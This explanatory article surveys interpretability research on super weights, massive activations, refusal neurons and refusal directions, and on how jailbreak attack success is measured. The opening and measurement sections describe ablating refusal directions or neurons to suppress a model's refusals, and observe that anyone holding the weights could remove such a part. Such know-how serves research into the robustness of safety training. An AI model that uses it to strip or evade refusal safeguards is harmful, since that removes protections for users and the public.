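# Super weights, refusal neurons and refusal directions: how far the functions of a language model sit in separate parts of it

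## Weights, neurons and directions, and how their effects are tested

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Everything it learned in training is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers. A small modern model has eight billion of them. Nobody chooses which weights a particular ability will depend on. Grammar, arithmetic or the habit of refusing to help with fraud could depend a little on nearly every weight, or almost entirely on a few.

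Some of a language model's abilities seem to depend on small, separate parts of it. Researchers have found super weights, single numbers whose removal destroys a model's ability to generate text, and refusal directions, patterns in a model's internal activity whose removal suppresses its refusals. Other researchers trace refusal to a small fraction of the neurons. If refusal does sit in a separate part of the network, a developer could protect that part while retraining the rest, and anyone with a copy of the weights could remove it. But the small part is a different kind of thing in each of these findings, and the evidence that it matters also differs.

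### How a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer works largely by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the whole computation as a running sum. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts the token's residual stream, and every layer then adds two things to it:

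new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

A final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because layers add to the stream and never overwrite it, its value at any depth is the starting vector plus everything earlier layers added. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single component contributed, although normalisation steps rescale the stream and complicate the sum a little.

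Attention blocks move information between tokens, and each block contains several heads. For every token, a head compares a query vector with key vectors from that token and the ones before it. It converts the matches into proportions that sum to one, then mixes a third set of vectors, called values, in those proportions.

The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) handles each token on its own. In Meta's Llama 3 models it has three matrices. The gate-projection and the up-projection each expand the stream into a longer list of numbers. The block passes the gate list through a curve that flattens negative values toward zero, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and uses the down-projection to shrink the result back to the width of the stream:

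MLP output = W_down · [ SiLU(W_gate · h) × (W_up · h) ]

Here h is the stream, after normalisation, and SiLU is the curve.

Training happens in two stages. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, describe a first stage of next-token prediction on about 15 trillion tokens. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language but does not yet behave like an assistant. Several rounds of further training on example answers and human preferences then produce the aligned model, and most of its safety behaviour comes from this second stage. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra found in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 4.0% of a set of 100 harmful prompts, while the aligned version refused 88.9%.

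### What a percentage counts

A weight is a single number in one of the model's matrices. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block, together with the weights that lead into and out of it. Its activation is one entry in the vector between the up-projection and the down-projection. A direction is a unit vector in the space of residual-stream activations, and the projection of the residual stream onto it measures the strength of the feature it represents.

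Neurons are natural units because the MLP block applies its activation function to each one separately. The residual stream has no such natural axes. Barez and colleagues explain that if the whole space is rotated and the matrices are adjusted to match, the model computes the same thing. A concept in the stream can therefore lie along any direction. Neurons are still imperfect units, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts.

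Percentages of weights, neurons and directions are not directly comparable. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and 14,336 neurons per layer, so it has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons. (Herring and colleagues list the model with 16 layers, but Meta's table gives 32.) Each neuron has a row of the gate-projection, a row of the up-projection and a column of the down-projection, each 4,096 weights long, for a total of 12,288 weights. So 0.1% of the neurons is about 459 neurons, which involve about 5.6 million weights.

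The MLP blocks hold 5.64 billion weights and the attention blocks hold 1.34 billion. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens for this model, so the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back hold another 1.05 billion. The total is 8.03 billion weights, and 0.0005% of that is about 40,000.

| Part | Share in its own units | Weights involved |
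|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of MLP neurons | 459 of 458,752 | 5.6 million |
| 0.0005% of all weights | 40,000 of 8.03 billion | 40,000 |
| One direction | 1 of 4,096 dimensions (0.024%) | up to 2.9 billion |

So the set of neurons is 140 times larger than the set of weights, though the two percentages differ by a factor of 200 and measure different things. A direction fits neither scale, because it is small as a description of activity but may be very large as a set of weights. This one is a single line in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but all 32 attention blocks and all 32 MLP blocks can write to it. Stopping them by editing weights requires changing every matrix that adds to the residual stream, and in this model those matrices hold 2.9 billion numbers, more than a third of the total.

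The word "neuron" can also mislead, because Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, use it for a single entry of a weight matrix. When they report that about 3% of "neurons" matter for safety and little else, they mean about 3% of weights, which is on the order of 200 million in a seven-billion-parameter model.

A training method can also change far more weights than the number of values it trains. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by keeping a weight matrix fixed and adding the product of two thin matrices to it. Only the numbers in the thin matrices are trained. At rank 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix needs 65,536 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million, but the added product changes practically every entry.

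### Removing a part

Ablating a part means setting it to zero, or to some neutral value, and seeing what changes. To ablate a weight, researchers replace it with zero in the matrix. To ablate a neuron, they hold its activation at zero, which has the same effect as zeroing its column in the down-projection. To ablate a direction, given by a unit vector r, they subtract from the residual stream h its component along r, leaving h − (r·h)r.

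Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that zero is seldom a principled choice of neutral value, because few components are normally at zero. Researchers often substitute a component's average activation instead, or its activation on another prompt, which is called patching. But the model may never produce the average either. If the joint values of two neurons always lie on a circle, for example, their average is inside the circle. Some of the damage after an ablation may then come from the unnatural value rather than from the missing information.

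Researchers also need to measure what the removal did, and they look at two things: the model's general ability and its refusals.

Perplexity tests general ability at its most basic, the prediction of ordinary text:

perplexity = exp( −average of log p(next token, given the text before it) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were picking evenly among ten tokens. A model that guessed evenly over Llama's vocabulary would score 128,256, and a damaged model can have an even higher, and therefore worse, perplexity by assigning high probability to wrong tokens. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Wei and colleagues average it over six tests and call the result utility. Herring and colleagues also measure fluency as one minus the fraction of repeated word sequences in an answer, which detects repetitive answers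 but not fluent nonsense.

Refusals are hard to measure because broken output can be counted as either a successful attack or a refusal. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share on which an attempt to get a harmful answer works, so it depends on how success is defined. Wei and colleagues count any answer without the usual refusal phrases as a success, which makes the attack success rate 100% minus the refusal rate and counts gibberish as a successful attack. The opposite error occurred when Herring and colleagues applied a strong intervention to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba. Their keyword classifier reported 98% refusals, up from 65.7%, because it counted degenerate text as refusal.

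Graded scores try to fix this by asking whether the answer would be of any use. In StrongREJECT, the scoring method that Souly, Lu and colleagues introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), a language model judges each answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1, so a refusal and an empty answer both score zero. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 responses, matching on refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the StrongREJECT rubric overstated it by 0.012. Those responses came from jailbreak prompts rather than from ablated models, so the gap may be a different size for ablated models. Phrase matching probably still overstates their harmfulness, at least where ablation garbles the output.

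Better automated evaluators still disagree with one another. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on the same human-labelled answers. On a set of 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, the best evaluator matched the human label 95.2% of the time. Another, from the JailbreakBench benchmark, was right about only 64.7% of the answers it labelled successful attacks.

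Errors of this kind distort a rate by a predictable amount. Suppose that an attack works on 10% of prompts, and that the judge catches 90% of real successes but also flags 20% of failures. The measured rate will be 0.9 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 27%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) uses this relation to argue that attack success rates from different studies often cannot be compared. It also argues that some "harmful" test prompts are not harmful, so an answer to them is weak evidence that an attack worked. Rates measured before and after an ablation, with the same prompts and the same judge, can be compared more safely, but this comparison also becomes doubtful if the ablation changes the style of the output enough to change the judge's error rate.

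### Four claims about a part

Even with sound measurements, an experiment can support any of four claims about a part of the network, and papers often shift from one claim to another.

A part *predicts* a behaviour if its activity shows whether the behaviour will occur. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a classifier can tell from one layer's activity whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable at that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes the refusal, since an earlier layer could be causing both the activity and the refusal.

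A part is *necessary* if removing (ablating) it makes the behaviour disappear. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before.

In the strict sense, a part is *sufficient* for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. In a looser sense, which fits most experiments on refusal directions, a part is sufficient if switching it on produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise have occurred.

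A behaviour is *separable* from other abilities to the degree that one can remove it without harming them. Barez and colleagues define a related score, specificity, as an ablation's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a list of control behaviours.

An invented network with three units, A, B and C, shows how much these can differ. All three units are on (1) when a prompt is harmful and off (0) when it is harmless. The network refuses when A + B exceeds 0.5. When B exceeds 0.5, it also labels the text as dangerous, to alert a human moderator. Unit C is not connected to anything.

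| Part | Predicts refusal? | Refusals after removal | Does switching it on cause refusal? | Labelling after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | All remain | No | Intact |
| A | Yes | All remain | Yes | Intact |
| B | Yes | All remain | Yes | Lost |
| A and B together | Yes | None remain | Yes | Lost |
| The two weights from A and B to the refusal output | Does not apply | None remain | Does not apply | Intact |

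C predicts refusal perfectly but does not contribute to it. A scores 1 for sufficiency, even in the strict sense, but 0 for necessity, because B still produces refusal when A is ablated. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that none of the three contributes to refusal.

Ablating A and B together stops the refusals but also ruins the labelling, so the specificity score is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the researcher had not tested labelling, the same pair would have scored a perfect 1, so a claim of separability depends on which control behaviours were tested. It also depends on the kind of part ablated. In this example, no choice of whole neurons removes refusal without breaking the labelling, but deleting two weights removes refusal and leaves the labelling intact.

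We only partly know how much of this happens in real models. Mueller calls the case of A and B overdetermination, and compares it to two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. If either child had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken. As of 2024, nobody had shown a pure case in a large language model, where the effects of different components usually add up, so that removing one has at least some effect. Researchers already knew of a related phenomenon, the Hydra effect, in which later layers of some models change their behaviour after an ablation and make up for the missing part.

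Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, describes the mismatch between patching and ablation exactly for an idealised network in which the effects of the parts add up. Patching a part from one prompt into another changes the output by the difference between the part's activity levels on the two prompts, while ablating it changes the output by its activity level on the current prompt. The size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other, and Khemais constructs cases where patching any single part flips the decision but ablating any single part does not. Small transformers trained on artificial tasks showed the predicted effects, though the additive assumption was less accurate where removing an attention head also disturbed the MLP block after it.

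These results favour testing parts in sets rather than one by one. Mueller also recommends switching a part on where it is normally off, as well as ablating it where it is on. Clean results are still rare, and Barez and colleagues estimate that an identified mechanism typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. They also ask for an easy control, which is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen parts. If removing 459 selected neurons halves the number of refusals, removing 459 random ones should leave it roughly unchanged.

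## Super weights: single parameters a model cannot do without

Some language models depend so heavily on a single weight that they cannot write a sentence without it. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on Llama-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with about seven billion weights. The intact model completed "My favorite condiment is" with "mustard", but with one weight set to zero, it produced a jumble of punctuation, Greek letters and a Chinese character.

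Most of the team worked at Apple, which has published the positions of the super weights in nine open models, all from 2023 or 2024. Yu and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025.

### One weight against 7,000

Yu and colleagues tested Llama-7B on seven benchmarks without giving it worked examples. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in the other six it chooses from a set of answers. They also measured its perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) and web pages (C4).

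| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 73.51% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 0.52% | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22% | 69.88% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight zeroed, its activation restored | 50.09% | 12.79% | 721 | 476 |

An average of 35% is only slightly better than pure guessing, which would score about 30%. On LAMBADA, which has no answer options to guess from, accuracy fell almost to zero. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose 214-fold. The paper's abstract gives the increase as three orders of magnitude, which is more than this table shows, though other models fare worse. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that zeroing the published super weights of five models raised perplexity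 more than 3,600-fold in one of them, OLMo-1B.

As a control, Yu and colleagues kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight. Average accuracy fell by 0.9 points. On Barez and colleagues' necessity score, the super weight scores 0.50 for average accuracy and 0.99 for LAMBADA. The first figure is low mainly because guessing keeps multiple-choice accuracy from falling to zero.

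### Finding a super weight from two spikes

Yu and colleagues used massive activations, which Sun and colleagues had described earlier in 2024, to find super weights without testing each of Llama-7B's seven billion weights. Massive activations are a few entries in the residual stream that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They occur at a fixed position and have nearly the same value whatever the prompt. In Llama-7B, the massive activation first appears right after the down-projection of an early layer, so Yu and colleagues looked for its cause there.

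The down-projection turns a list of MLP activations x into an output y. Each entry of the output is a sum of products:

y_j = W_j1 · x_1 + W_j2 · x_2 + W_j3 · x_3 + …

Each output y_j is the sum of the products W_jk · x_k over all k, which for all tokens at once is Y = XWᵀ. Normally the sum consists of thousands of small products. But if one activation x_k is huge and its weight W_jk is also large, their product dominates the sum and y_j ≈ W_jk · x_k. The position of the output spike then gives the weight's row, j, and the position of the input spike gives its column, k.

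Here is an invented down-projection with four inputs and three outputs:

| | Input 1 = 1 | Input 2 = −2 | Input 3 = 50 | Input 4 = 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 100.7 |
| Row 3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.04 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

The output spikes in row 2 and the input spikes in column 3, so the candidate super weight is the 2.0 in row 2, column 3. It contributes 100 of the 100.7 in the output, and setting it to zero leaves 0.7. The largest weight in the matrix is the 2.5 in row 3, but it multiplies an input of only 3, so it contributes 7.5.

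In Llama-7B both spikes occur in the third layer, at output entry 3,968 and input entry 7,003. The super weight is therefore in row 3,968 and column 7,003 of that layer's down-projection. (A figure caption in the paper swaps rows and columns. But the matrix has one row for each of the 4,096 entries in this model's residual stream, so 7,003 cannot be a row.)

Finding a super weight takes one pass through the model, on any prompt. To look for more, the researchers set that weight to zero and run the model again, repeating this until the largest activations have shrunk to a fraction of their former size.

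Results from a single prompt can be misleading. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, applied the method to newer models and found spikes that appeared with the original paper's demonstration prompt but vanished in an average over 100 varied prompts. A pair of spikes therefore identifies only a candidate, which has to be tested by setting the weight to zero and checking whether the model still writes coherently. Other spikes persist across inputs. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B and found nine positions that spiked every time, although Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for that model.

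Size alone does not reliably identify super weights. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest down-projection weights in five other models, with no measurable effect. In *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026) instead flagged columns whose largest weight was at least 1,000 times the column's median weight size. This rule recovered the published super-weight positions in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B without running the models. In the invented matrix above, the ratio of a weight's size to its column's median is 50 for the super weight and 12.5 for the larger weight in column 4.

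Each column holds one neuron's outgoing weights, so the ratio also means that the super weight in these models belongs to a neuron that writes almost exclusively to one entry of the residual stream. Zeroing the weight therefore comes close to ablating the whole neuron.

### From the weight to the next word

The effect begins in an early MLP block, where the gate and up projections together give one neuron a large activation. The super weight multiplies this activation and writes the product into one entry of the residual stream, typically at the first token of the text. This entry is the massive activation, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation because a super weight causes it. Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B shrank the super activation by 75%.

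Layers only add to the stream, and a skip connection carries the existing values past each layer unchanged. A very large entry therefore stays very large unless a later layer adds an equally large value of the opposite sign in the same place. In Llama-7B, the super activation kept the same size and position through the rest of the network.

The super weight lowers the probability that the model outputs stopwords, which are common tokens with little meaning, such as "the" or a comma. Yu and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over 500 LAMBADA prompts, with and without the weight. Removing it made "the" roughly twice as likely, the full stop five times as likely and the comma ten times as likely. Words with more meaning became two to three times less likely. Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B showed the same shift towards stopwords.

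In one of their examples, the intact Llama-7B completed "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold" at a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Removing the weight seems to have flattened the whole distribution as well as favouring stopwords, since even the top word had such a low probability. *Superweight Surgery*, a blog post about a small experiment on OLMo-1B, gives a longer example. With one weight zeroed, the model placed Tokyo "in the ocean", repeated the phrase, and then repeated "the".

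It is still unclear why a huge activation near the start of the network should keep the probabilities of stopwords low at the end. A short outside review, Graphcore Research's *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, points out that the paper does not fully explain this. Normalisation may be part of the answer. Before the stream enters a block, the model divides it by a measure of its overall size, so one enormous entry makes all the others smaller. Qiu argued in a 2026 talk, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, that such outliers serve to rescale the other entries in this way.

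Yu and colleagues also tested whether super weights are connected to attention sinks. Many attention heads put a large share of their attention on the first token, which is also where super activations usually appear. They expected the sinks to disappear when they removed the super weight, but the sinks remained even though the model's text became incoherent. The result may depend on the model, since Wesel found that removing super weights from Qwen3-MoE, a newer model from Alibaba, weakened attention to the first token.

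### Putting the activation back

Yu and colleagues concluded that the super activation explains only part of the influence of the super weight that creates it. They set the super weight in Llama-7B to zero, then restored the super activation at the layer where it first appears. Restoring it raised average accuracy from 35.14% to 50.09%, which is about 42% of the accuracy lost by zeroing the weight. If the weight acted only through the activation, this should have recovered all the lost accuracy.

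It probably explains less than 42%. On two of the seven benchmarks, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the repaired model's published scores match the intact model's to two decimal places. On the other five, the repaired model recovered only between 17% and 43% of the loss, so the two exact matches look like a copying error. Without those two benchmarks, the overall recovery falls to 31%.

Perplexity recovered even less. On WikiText-2, it was 5.67 in the intact model, 1,211 before the restoration and 721 after it. Perplexity is an exponential, so the fair comparison is on a log scale, where the restoration undid only about 10% of the damage on both WikiText-2 and C4.

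The rest of the effect may come from other tokens. The super weight multiplies its neuron's activation at every token, including those without a spike, but the restoration put back only the super activation.

The repair in *Superweight Surgery* fits this explanation. Zeroing one of OLMo-1B's two super weights raised perplexity on a slice of WikiText-2 from 17.4 to 2,884. The blogger then froze the model and trained a small correction to the same row of the down-projection, which let other neurons write to the same entry of the stream at every token. Perplexity fell to 25.2, which reversed about 93% of the increase in log perplexity. The correction was spread over tens of entries in the row rather than simply rebuilding the missing weight, and keeping only the 16 largest made the model much worse.

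This is weak evidence about Llama-7B, because it comes from a different model and a trained correction can learn to do things that the original weight never did. But it does show that a super weight is necessary only while the model's other weights stay fixed, since a little retraining can make up for its loss.

### Number, position and size

The published list covers nine models. Layers count from zero, so layer 2 is the third layer.

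| Model | Super weights | Layers | Neurons involved | Stream entries they write to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-30B | 3 | 3 and 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7 and 24 | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 2 and 4 | 2 | 3 |

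All of these weights are in down-projections. Yu and colleagues describe them as always being in an early layer, but one of OLMo-7B's is in layer 24 of 32. Five of the models have more than one super weight, and in four of those, all the super weights write to the same entry of the stream. In the fifth, Phi-3-mini, the six super weights belong to two neurons, which each write to the same three entries.

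Training a model to follow instructions does not seem to move its super weights. Yu and colleagues found the super weights of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat at the same coordinates as in the base models.

They also tried enlarging the super weights by factors of up to three. At the best factor, average accuracy rose from 70.12% to 70.51% in Llama-7B, and by 0.04 to 0.10 points in Llama-13B, Llama-30B and Mistral-7B. These gains are tiny, and they are probably overstated because the researchers chose each factor by its score on the same benchmarks. The largest gain came in a compressed version of Llama-7B, whose accuracy rose from 66.19% to 67.54%.

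### Compressing a model around its super weights

The main practical use of super weights so far is in quantisation, which saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces those values evenly between the smallest and the largest weight in a block.

One outlier can make the rounding much coarser for every other weight in the block. If the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, except for one weight of 2.0, the 16 values are 0.14 apart, and every ordinary weight becomes either −0.1 or 0.04. If the compression program sets the outlier aside first, the values are only 0.013 apart and the ordinary weights keep most of their differences.

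Yu and colleagues therefore clip the outliers, round all the weights, and put the super weight back at its original precision. Rounding weights in larger blocks usually reduces a model's accuracy, and this method lessened the loss. For activations, they replace the super activation with the median, round, and then restore its original value. With 8-bit weights and activations, plain rounding raised Llama-7B's WikiText-2 perplexity from 5.68 to 5.83, and restoring the super activation lowered it to 5.74. SmoothQuant, an established method that needs sample data to rescale every channel, reached 5.71.

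The benefit of handling the super activation varies a lot between models. In OLMo-7B, it removed more than three-quarters of the perplexity increase caused by plain rounding. In Mistral-7B, it removed 14% of the increase on WikiText-2 and 25% on C4, and in Llama-2-7B it removed even less. Yu and colleagues suspect that Mistral's normalisation layers already suppress the super activation.

Some older compression methods protected super weights unintentionally. AWQ, which searches for scaling factors that reduce rounding error, enlarges Llama-7B's super weight twelvefold before rounding. SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05% of weights at full precision, and Yu and colleagues found the super weights among them every time.

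Ren and colleagues later found the same sensitivity when they compressed Llama-2-7B to 4 bits per weight with a method that rebuilds small blocks of weights from random patterns. Errors in a single column containing a super weight caused 0.020 of the 0.067 increase in prediction error. The method reproduced the super weight itself fairly well, but it also added part of that large value to the near-zero weights in the same block, and the massive activation amplified those errors.

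Putzky, Genzel and colleagues (2026), in *Float8@2bits*, kept whole down-projections at 8 bits if they contained a super weight, and compressed the other layers much further. This restored the expected quality in the integer version of their method and helped two existing methods, NF4 and HQQ. To detect super weights, they had to set the spike threshold by hand for each model family, at 50 for the Llama models that needed it and 200 for Qwen3.

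### General fluency, not refusal

These experiments do not connect a super weight to a particular behaviour. Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B lowered the score on all seven benchmarks, which range from science questions to everyday common sense. Barez and colleagues' specificity score is 1 when an ablation harms only its target. Here it is only 0.30, even with LAMBADA, the worst-hit benchmark, as the target and the other six as controls.

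Yu and colleagues did not measure refusals. A model without its super weight would presumably stop refusing harmful requests, since it can hardly write at all, but that would not show where refusal resides. The super weights are at the same coordinates in the base models, which have not been trained to refuse, so the safety training of Llama-2-7B-chat did not create its super weight. To show that a part of the network is responsible for refusal in particular, an experimenter has to remove it and still get fluent, useful text.

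## Which models have super weights and how they form

Apple has published super weights for only nine models, too few to show how common they are. In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues tested ten models. In five, they zeroed weights at the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published. In the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projections.

| Model | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
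|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 published | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 published | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 published | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 published | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 published | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 largest | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
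| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 largest | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

ARC-Easy consists of school science questions with four answer options, so guessing scores about 25%. (Llama-3-8B is not on Apple's list, but Subramanian and colleagues credit its coordinates to the same paper.)

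The abstract concludes that the damage "does not universally apply to all LLMs". The table doesn't support that, because its two halves test different things. A large weight does little if its input is small. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet removing them was harmless. The bottom half therefore shows only that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is a super weight. To show that a model has no super weights, a researcher would have to look for the paired activation spikes, zero the candidates and find no damage.

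Llama-3.2-1B, one of the five models that seemed unaffected, does have super weights. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) searched it for spikes and found four candidates, all belonging to a single neuron in layer 1. With those four weights zeroed, the model produced repetitive, uninformative text. It is still unknown whether the other four models have super weights.

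### How much the measure matters

The damage to OLMo-7B looks severe when measured by perplexity but moderate when measured by accuracy. Its perplexity rose almost 4,400-fold, more than OLMo-1B's, but it lost only 27% of its accuracy above chance, while OLMo-1B lost 94%. Phi-3-mini's perplexity rose only 374-fold, but it lost 84% of its accuracy above chance.

A damaged model can still do well on the benchmark because it only has to rank four fixed answers. If the damage makes all four far less likely by about the same factor, the right one still ranks first. Writing is harder because the model chooses from its whole vocabulary at every step, and each bad token becomes part of the text it has to continue. OLMo-7B may also have kept more ability because Subramanian and colleagues zeroed only two of its four published super weights.

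In a test of OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages, 58 weight positions produced one of the largest spikes at least once. Nine of them did so in every passage, while the next most frequent did so in only 63.3%.

The nine positions span layers 1 to 12 of the 16-layer model, while the two published super weights are both in layer 1. The test measured how regularly each position spikes but did not zero the nine one by one, so the model may not need some of the other seven. The test also used passages from only one collection of Wikipedia text.

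### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP block in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts. A small matrix called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. The layer then adds their outputs, weighted by their scores. Since each token uses only a few experts, it would be surprising if the whole model depended on one of them.

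Su and colleagues nevertheless found what they call super experts. An expert qualifies if it is in a layer where massive activations form and its largest down-projection output is both in the top 0.5% for the whole model and more than a tenth of the model's maximum. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 6,144 experts, three stand out, with peak outputs of 744, 540 and 430, while the next highest is 63.5.

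| Model | Super experts removed | WikiText-2 perplexity | Average accuracy, nine benchmarks | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.2% → 55.0% | 89.6% → 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.3% → 43.9% | 37.8% → 9.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8% → 49.4% | 57.3% → 24.3% |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen experts changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 points, even when they came from the same layers as the super experts. The base models and their further-trained versions had the same super experts.

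The larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite pattern to OLMo-7B. Removing ten of its 15,677 experts raised perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its score on the competition problems in MATH-500 fell from 97.6% to 4.0%, and it solved none of the problems from two recent AIME contests. In nearly every MATH-500 answer, it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token of text it didn't write, so it may not reflect a failure that builds up over a long answer.

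An expert contains millions of weights, so these experiments don't show that any single weight is essential. Wesel looked for such weights in a small test that the company Ceramic AI published in September 2025. All four mixture-of-experts models in the test had candidate super weights. When Wesel zeroed them, Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently, but there was no significant effect on the other three models, including Moonlight. Qwen3-MoE's three super weights are in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had found, and all three weights write to the same entry of the residual stream.

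Qwen3-MoE scored better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, even without its super weights. Wesel compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the scoring was lenient in the same way as it was on ARC-Easy.

The two studies differ on how removing these parts affects the end of an answer. Su and colleagues conclude that without its super experts a model can't determine where to stop. In Wesel's test, removing the super weights made Qwen3-MoE more likely to end its message, often immediately, and Wesel had to sample more randomly to get longer output. The studies used different prompts and removed different parts, so both observations could be right, but neither supports a general rule about stopping.

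Wesel suggests that Qwen3-MoE is the exception because of how its developers balanced the load among experts. Training usually penalises a router that sends too many tokens to one expert. Qwen3's developers applied the penalty over a whole batch of training text rather than each small part of it, which lets individual experts specialise more. Nobody has tested this explanation by training models that differ only in how the penalty is applied. The search could also have missed some super weights, because in some models a spike remained at only one end of the down-projection, and the method cannot trace such a spike to a weight.

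### How one layer produces a massive activation

In many models, the activation spike appears almost entirely within a single early layer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced it in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's activations are ordinary until layer 7. In that layer, the normalisation step before the MLP block enlarges the first token more than the others, and the MLP block produces most of the remaining increase. The token's largest activations become several hundred times their previous size.

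Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how an MLP block can amplify one token so strongly. (This is a different group from the Sun and colleagues who described massive activations in 2024.) For the token that spikes, the SiLU curve hardly changes the gate value, so a neuron's activation is roughly a product of two numbers:

activation ≈ (g · h) × (u · h)

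Here h is the normalised stream, and g and u are the neuron's rows in the gate-projection and up-projection. In the neurons responsible, g and u are nearly parallel, so the activation grows with the square of the token's projection onto their shared direction. If the products of h with g and u are both 2 for an ordinary token and both 30 for the first token, the activations are 4 and 900. The down-projection then multiplies the first token's activation by a large weight and adds the result to the stream.

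Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, found a known super weight by a different method. They searched Llama-2-7B for neurons with unusually large gate and up rows and identified neuron 7,890 in layer 1, which writes mainly to a few residual stream entries, such as 2,533. Apple lists the model's super weight at row 2,533 and column 7,890.

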